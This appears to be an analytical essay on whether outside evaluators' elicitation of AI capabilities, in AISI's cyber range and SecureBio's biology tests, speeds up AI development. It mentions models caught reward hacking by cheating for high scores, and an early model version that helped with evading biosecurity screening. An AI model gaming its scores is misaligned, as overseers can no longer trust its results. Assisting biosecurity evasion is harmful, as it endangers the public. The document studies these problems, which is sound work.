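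### Zero Energy: a harder test or a better method?

AISI's specialists have put much of their effort into designing tests. The institute moved from adapted public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges to its own simulated networks because the public challenges were unrealistic and too simple, and rarely included the monitoring that defenders do (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

The hardest of these networks so far is Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI planted no weakness for the model to find, so the model had to discover its own way in.

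AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models, all tested with their hacking safeguards off:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had expected the range to last much longer. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

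Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes important limits to these results. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. AISI also made a set-up mistake that gave the models more initial access than it intended, though still no passwords. The models started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.

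AISI contributed a harder test, but its results give little evidence that its elicitation method was better. The Astra models solved the range every time, so a better scaffold could only have made them faster or cheaper. Better elicitation could have mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI acknowledged might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If OpenAI's engineers solved the range with that model, they would show that the developer had the better elicitation, though AISI solving it first would be some evidence that AISI's was better.

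A harder test can reveal a difference between models that an easier one hides, even when nobody changes how the models are run. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol had 94%, a lead of 6 percentage points. On the harder FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and devices with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, a lead of 23 points. GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a database system.

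Good tests of this kind need people who know how to secure a real network or judge whether a flaw is new. Their labour costs far more than the computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy probably cost about $2,000 in total, while work on the range took five months. A developer could hire the same experts, but a government institute can consult the agency that defends its country's networks.

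Specialists' tests can also support different conclusions about the same model. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of FrontierCyber's "Elite" challenges. AISI thought the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. These findings are compatible because a model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can either find and exploit new flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish. FrontierCyber is closer to the first criterion and Zero Energy to the second.

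OpenAI had published its Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra almost three months before AISI published these results. AISI confirmed OpenAI's estimate with a test that OpenAI had not designed. That is valuable to a government deciding how much to trust the company, but it didn't show that the model could do more than OpenAI thought.

### Two tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biology

Elicitation is harder to compare in biology than in hacking because answers can rarely be checked automatically. A scaffold can try an attack twenty times and keep the attempt that crashes the program, but it can't pick out the best plan for an experiment unless someone runs the experiment or an expert marks the answer. AISI also found that larger token budgets barely improved models' scores on medical conversations. In biology, specialists may therefore matter more for writing questions and judging answers than for designing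 scaffolds.

OpenAI and SecureBio both tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November. It had several versions of the model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio could therefore easily tell whether a protected version was refusing a task or was unable to do it.

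SecureBio found the model highly capable in biology but saw no sudden jump from earlier models, with some scores higher and others lower. OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical risk but not Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The two conclusions are consistent, and nothing in SecureBio's summary suggests that it found abilities OpenAI missed.

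OpenAI also relied on people outside the company. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of its newer tests. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for this test, so the model could not have read the answers in training. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and accuracy and novelty are scored separately. In the third test, an outside firm, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a laboratory procedure the model could carry out in simulation.

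These tests involve different tasks from SecureBio's, so we can't tell from the scores which organisation got more out of the model. To find out, both would have to run the same version of the model on the same questions, each with its own prompts and tools, and have the same experts mark the answers without knowing which organisation had produced them.

SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of the model, with its external filters off, rarely refused a set of requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models had usually refused in the same test. SecureBio told OpenAI, which either had not noticed the problem or had not yet fixed it. Within weeks, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The update made the model less willing to help with a dangerous task without making it more capable.

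## Does publishing outside elicitation research speed up AI development?

SecureBio's warning led to a safety fix, but a published elicitation method could help developers build more capable models sooner. Spillover is progress in AI capability that would have come later, or not at all, without safety research. Its size depends on how much the method improves models, whether developers already know it, whether they adopt it, and how soon they would have found it themselves.

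### Calculating spillover

Suppose an evaluator publishes a scaffold that raises a model's score on a coding benchmark by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the method is new to the leading developer and, if it is new, a 50% chance the developer adopts it. The expected gain in the developer's score is 10 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 percentage point, and it lasts only until the developer would have found the method on its own.

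To convert a 10-point gain into time, suppose the developer's score would rise by 2 points a month without the method, and the developer would have found the method in three months. The gain equals five months of ordinary progress, but publication can't bring any result forward by more than three months. A score that the developer reaches on the day of publication arrives three months early, and one that it reaches two months after publication arrives one month early. Over the three months, results arrive a month and a half early on average. Since there is only a 10% chance that the method is both new and adopted, the expected acceleration is about 0.15 months, or four to five days. If the developer would have taken a year to find the method, the expected acceleration would be up to about two weeks.

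This leaves out compounding. If a better coding agent made the developer's own research 10% faster for those three months, the developer would still be about nine days ahead after the date of rediscovery. With the same 10% chance, the expected permanent gain is about one day.

These factors also depend on each other. Developers look hardest for large gains, so a 30-point gain is less likely to be new to them than a 2-point gain, but they are more likely to adopt it if it is new. A few rare papers can therefore account for most of the total effect. In the three-month example, the expected effect is 1 point for three months, or 3 point-months. If one paper in a hundred described a 30-point gain that a developer adopted and would otherwise have missed for a year, that paper would contribute 360 point-months and more than double the average for all hundred. An institute that reviews its work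 before publication should mostly look for papers like that one.

The real values are uncertain, but there is some evidence about size and time. METR's own work added 8 points to GPT-4's score as an agent, compared with 26 from OpenAI's post-training. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, outsiders' leads lasted from less than two weeks to about six months before a developer's model passed them. A developer that passes an outsider's score may not have found the outsider's method, but it then needs that method less. The chances that a method is new and that a developer adopts it are much harder to estimate.

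### Have developers adopted evaluators' methods?

Developers do adopt outsiders' testing tools. OpenAI ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Harbor, a test harness from the Laude Institute. The agent inside Harbor was OpenAI's own Codex, so OpenAI borrowed a way to measure the model, not a way to improve it. Anthropic came closer to borrowing an improvement when it used Princeton's mini-SWE-agent, which is a scaffold, but this probably made its results easier to compare with others' rather than making its model more capable.

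Outsiders have also prompted developers to act by reporting problems. ARC Prize and SecureBio both did this with OpenAI, but neither gave OpenAI a new way to raise a model's performance. Step-by-step reasoning isn't a clear example of outside research speeding up development either, because people at OpenAI had reportedly discussed it before outsiders found it.

No developer in these cases demonstrably took an elicitation method from an outside evaluator. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because companies seldom explain where a training idea came from, and an engineer who tries something from a paper may not record the source.

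It is hard to trace where an idea came from. One example is compaction, in which a scaffold summarizes a model's earlier work so the model can continue a long task. Vaughan explains in *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2026) that before OpenAI trained a model for compaction, models had not learned to expect these summaries and lost track of what they were doing on very long tasks. Both outsiders and developers had built scaffolds that summarized this way, so an outsider's version might have influenced OpenAI, or OpenAI might have noticed the problem in its own agents.

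In November 2025, OpenAI reported that 95% of its engineers used Codex every week, and that those engineers were submitting about 70% more code changes than before they adopted it. A company whose staff run into an agent's failures that often will probably find most of the useful fixes for coding quickly. It may take longer to rediscover fixes in fields where its staff don't use the model themselves.

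Leaving a method unpublished does not stop it from reaching developers either. Evaluators often send the developer a private report before they publish, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the report describes a new method, that developer gets it before its competitors do.

### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano set out the best-known argument for publication in 2023, when he headed the Alignment Research Center. The center's evaluation team, which later became METR, had just published results without transcripts or details of its agents. Christiano wrote at the team's request but spoke only for himself. He thought the team should eventually share much more, including its tasks, its results and its analysis of what agents did well and badly. He also favored sharing small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the results.

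His main reason was that the people who work with language models every day learn least from such information, because they already have a good sense of what the models can do, while legislators and most other researchers do not. He also thought that the people most eager to scale up AI were already running short of computing power, money and trained scientists, so exciting more of them would have less and less effect. Governments, by contrast, respond to clear evidence and consensus. Developers might benefit too, because a company that underestimates its model may not protect it well enough against theft.

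Christiano also argued that making some easy improvements to agents early would speed up AI now but leave fewer of them for later. In 2023 companies were spending billions on larger models and, he suggested, perhaps only millions on agents. If agents mattered a great deal, this gap would leave easy improvements that companies would rush to make once they started investing seriously. He guessed that a day gained now would mean half a day less progress later, and considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable.

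He also valued later time more highly, because researchers and governments would do more about AI risk once the systems were visibly dangerous. Suppose that each day of acceleration now gives back *c* days later, and that a later day is worth *w* of today's days. The net effect, in today's days, is *cw* − 1:

| Days given back later (*c*) | If a later day is worth 2 | If a later day is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
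| 0.9 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 |

With Christiano's central guesses of 0.5 and 2, acceleration from better agents is exactly neutral. He said a later day might often be worth much more than 2, which would make the acceleration beneficial.

The last row covers the case in which progress now also speeds up progress later. Christiano expected this in areas that already had heavy investment, since the effects have to average out to zero across all kinds of AI progress. He gave agents a *c* above zero because companies were investing so little in them. Developers now sell agents as major products and train models specifically to act as agents, so by his reasoning *c* should be lower today and could be negative. The same investment makes it less likely that an outsider's method is new. Each day of acceleration may therefore do more harm than in 2023,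 but a publication probably causes fewer days of acceleration.

Christiano thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. From this he made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the drawbacks.

Even if that ratio is right, it doesn't justify publishing everything. Suppose a full report with the scaffold's code has a benefit of 7 and a harm of 1, for a net benefit of 6. Without the code, the benefit might be 6.5 and the harm 0.3, for a net benefit of 6.2. The evaluator should then leave out the code, even though the full report is worth publishing. Christiano was willing to share agent designs only when they are difficult to separate from the rest of the report.

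One reader of his post thought the most important consideration was what people would have built anyway, and gave the example of ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody had told to destroy humanity. If users are about to build such an agent, an evaluator does little harm by trying it first in a controlled setting, but might do more harm by building a much better version or building it much sooner than users would have.

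### Did readable agents stay separate from end-to-end training?

Christiano was relatively relaxed about improving agents because he thought they were an unusually safe kind of AI. An agent made of steps that people can read is easier to supervise than one large system that works everything out internally. He also expected that knowing how to build such agents would be at best marginally relevant to end-to-end training, in which developers reward a model for the final result without specifying how to reach it.

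Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, disagreed. He expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated, game-like environments, which would make the agents hard to audit. Christiano replied that such training would make little difference to how well agents worked, and offered to bet on the general trend. He also predicted that trained agents would still reason in steps that looked readable, divide tasks into understandable parts and use tools made for people.

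Habryka was right about the training. Reinforcement learning made much more than a marginal difference to Moonshot's research agent, and Moonshot later used it for Kimi K2.5's sub-agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), creating a sub-agent is one of the actions the model can choose during training. Moonshot reported up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6.

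Christiano was closer to the truth about what such agents would look like. They mostly still write out their reasoning, run ordinary commands and delegate recognisable tasks. But readable steps have not made them as safe as he hoped. He thought agents might become about as useful as people before they showed serious reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. METR has since caught several models doing this.

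An idea from a scaffold can therefore end up in a model's weights, where it benefits every user, so the possible gain from spillover is larger than Christiano assumed. But reinforcement learning can also produce the same habit without a published scaffold, as it did in the earlier example of a model that learned to write its own tests. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of coding, developers would probably rediscover a useful habit quickly. A published method may stay useful for longer in work that is hard to score automatically, such as planning an experiment.

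Habryka also suspected that outsiders build elaborate scaffolds partly because they can't train the models. Another reader had pointed to Voyager, an agent that uses a detailed scaffold to play Minecraft, whose makers had shown that its separate parts mattered. Habryka accepted the example but thought OpenAI would solve the same problem mostly through reinforcement learning, with a much simpler scaffold. If so, outsiders spend much of their ingenuity making up for being unable to train the models, and developers have little use for the results.

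None of this refutes the rest of Christiano's case. Habryka still thought sharing information about capabilities was good on balance. Christiano agreed with another commenter that people could support publication for that reason alone, whatever they thought about the safety of agents.

### Cotra's survey

In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra asked people in AI safety whether paying for better measurements of AI would do more harm than good. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and wanted to invite proposals for measuring what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She expected this work to bring very capable AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed the harm.

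Cotra worried about the unilateralist's curse. If ten funders consider a harmful project and nine correctly reject it, the project still goes ahead when the tenth overestimates its value. She therefore wanted to know whether most well-informed people would rather stop the project. She wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing extreme risks from AI, and 30 replied. Of these, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative, and four had no idea.

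Many respondents were less comfortable than these totals suggest. When Cotra asked for their first instinct, 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Most respondents, 25 in all, rated their independence from other people's opinions at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Even if all 17 people who did not reply had opposed the project, most of the 47 would still have been in favour, with 25 for it and 18 against.

Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on what the money paid for. He thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training an advanced language model in many game environments, but that fine-tuning runs under about $1 million were probably good. Most outside elicitation costs much less than $1 million and involves little or no training. AISI's hacking tests, for instance, cost about $10 a run. A dollar limit also loosens over time, because the same money buys more computation each year.

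Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, answered that he had no idea. He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would give people a false sense of security and miss the real problems. Even accurate evaluations might not help, because he saw no workable plan for responding when they revealed dangerous abilities. He would have preferred immediate hard limits on capabilities, although he accepted that evaluations could help enforce them. His doubt is about the benefits of publication, so it would apply even if there were no spillover.

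One critic argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the 47 people herself, and began her request by saying that she wanted to launch the project. Because the survey was not anonymous, respondents who hoped for a grant might have hesitated to tell her that her plan was harmful. Cotra tried to include people from different schools of thought, and she disclosed that she was married to Christiano, which made his organisation's evaluation team ineligible for the funding.

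The survey is reasonable evidence that few established people in the field wanted to stop this kind of measurement in 2023. It is less relevant to publishing elicitation methods, because Cotra asked about funding measurements, not releasing prompts or scaffolds. In a later call for research, Open Philanthropy wrote that researchers still did not understand how fine-tuning, scaffolds and similar improvements would affect models' performance.

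### A dilemma for evaluators

Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company, thinks evaluators do harm whether or not they are good at elicitation. In a post after GPT-5's release, he argued that companies move on to new models so quickly that existing ones have many untapped abilities. He concluded that a model could be well past a safety limit by the time a test shows it reaching that limit. In the discussion, he told evaluators that they either miss the relevant abilities and create false confidence, or do "public competitive elicitation & amplification work". He applied this to METR and to AI Village, a public project in which AI agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals.

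Several people disputed the premise that so much ability goes unused. One commenter thought the amount of untapped ability had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out most of the ability that is easy to reach. Evaluators could estimate the rest by assuming a model might do as well on messy real-world work as on the tasks developers had trained it for. The commenter guessed that using vast amounts of computation on each task might reveal abilities 6 to 12 months early, at a much higher cost.

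Another commenter noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line and 74% with a fuller set-up. The commenter added that METR had put a lot of work into its own scaffolds but gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve the models. On this view, evaluators don't miss much and have little to teach developers. The commenter was more worried that further training could reveal untapped abilities, and cited reasoning models as an example.

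Alfour answered that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor exist for a reason, and that METR's business isn't building coding agents. METR later found that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own scaffolds, which supports his critics. He also argued that even an hour of learning to write better prompts can improve results a lot, and that in three years people will know much more about how to use today's models. This last point is stronger, because nobody can test a model with methods that don't exist yet.

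His critics were thinking mostly of coding. One participant thought that models' mistakes in AI Village and in simulated shops came largely from poor elicitation, because developers had put far more effort into coding agents. Anthropic similarly said that better instructions and tools would probably have fixed many of Claude's failures in its own experiment with running a small shop. Evaluators are therefore more likely to underestimate models in these less developed areas. They could also find something new there, but a coding company might have little use for it.

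The dilemma leaves out an evaluator who does about as well as the developer. Such an evaluator accurately measures what the developer can currently get from the model, but has nothing to teach the developer. The evaluator can also account for future methods by adding a safety margin to the score, without having to invent those methods.

An evaluator can also publish a result and withhold the method. One commenter imagined discovering that even GPT-3 could explain how to make a new biological weapon, given a strange enough prompt. The commenter thought policymakers should learn that this is possible, but that the prompt should stay secret. Secrecy makes the result harder for others to check. It also doesn't prevent all spillover into AI development, because engineers who learn that a large gain is possible have a reason to look for the method.

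Tests can speed up development even when evaluators keep their methods private. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that capability researchers might learn from the project which weaknesses to fix. He thought that the same objection applied to any serious evaluator, including METR and Apollo, and that the benefit of public awareness outweighed this risk. He asked his critics whether they would also want him to suppress information about what AI can do.

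A commenter replied that the danger lay in giving companies a test they could run repeatedly while improving a model, and that sharing what companies already know would do less harm. The commenter thought companies should at minimum never have direct access to the test. Kokotajlo accepted the distinction. UK AISI and Irregular both keep many of their hacking tasks private, which protects against developers using them this way and against models training on the answers. Public benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench lack this protection and may help developers more than any scaffold published alongside them.

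### What developers that are behind could learn

A method that the leading developer already knows may still be new to a smaller one that is behind. Suppose the 10-point scaffold has a 60% chance of being new to the smaller developer, and again a 50% chance of being adopted if it is new. The expected gain is 3 points, compared with 1 for the leader. If the smaller developer would otherwise have taken a year to find the method, the effect is 36 point-months, compared with 3 for the leader.

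This would narrow the leader's advantage without directly improving the most advanced models. The leader might then release models sooner or spend less time on safety tests. More companies would also have a given dangerous ability, and some of them may have weaker safeguards.

However, smaller developers can also learn from what larger developers publish. The command-line version of Codex is open source, so anyone can read how OpenAI's scaffold works, and Anthropic documents how Claude Code uses subagents. An outside evaluator who publishes another coding scaffold adds little. Evaluators' work on hacking or biology could add more, because companies have good reasons not to publish their most effective methods in those areas.

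Larger token budgets helped older models less than newer ones, so a developer with a less capable model might gain little from copying that setting. But better scaffolds can help weak models more, as Palisade's did with GPT-4o mini.

Leading developers can learn from others, too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reviews commercial systems and finds only one, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose developer has explicitly said in public that it used reinforcement learning to teach a model to direct sub-agents. Moonshot didn't release enough detail for others to reproduce the training, but its competitors now know that the approach works. We can't tell whether Moonshot got the idea from a published scaffold, a competitor's product or its own research.

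Spillover to a smaller developer is hardest to reverse when that developer releases its model's weights. An evaluator can take down a scaffold, and a company that sells access to a model can add safeguards or withdraw it. But if a developer trains an open-weight model to use the scaffold's method, anyone who has downloaded the model can keep running it.
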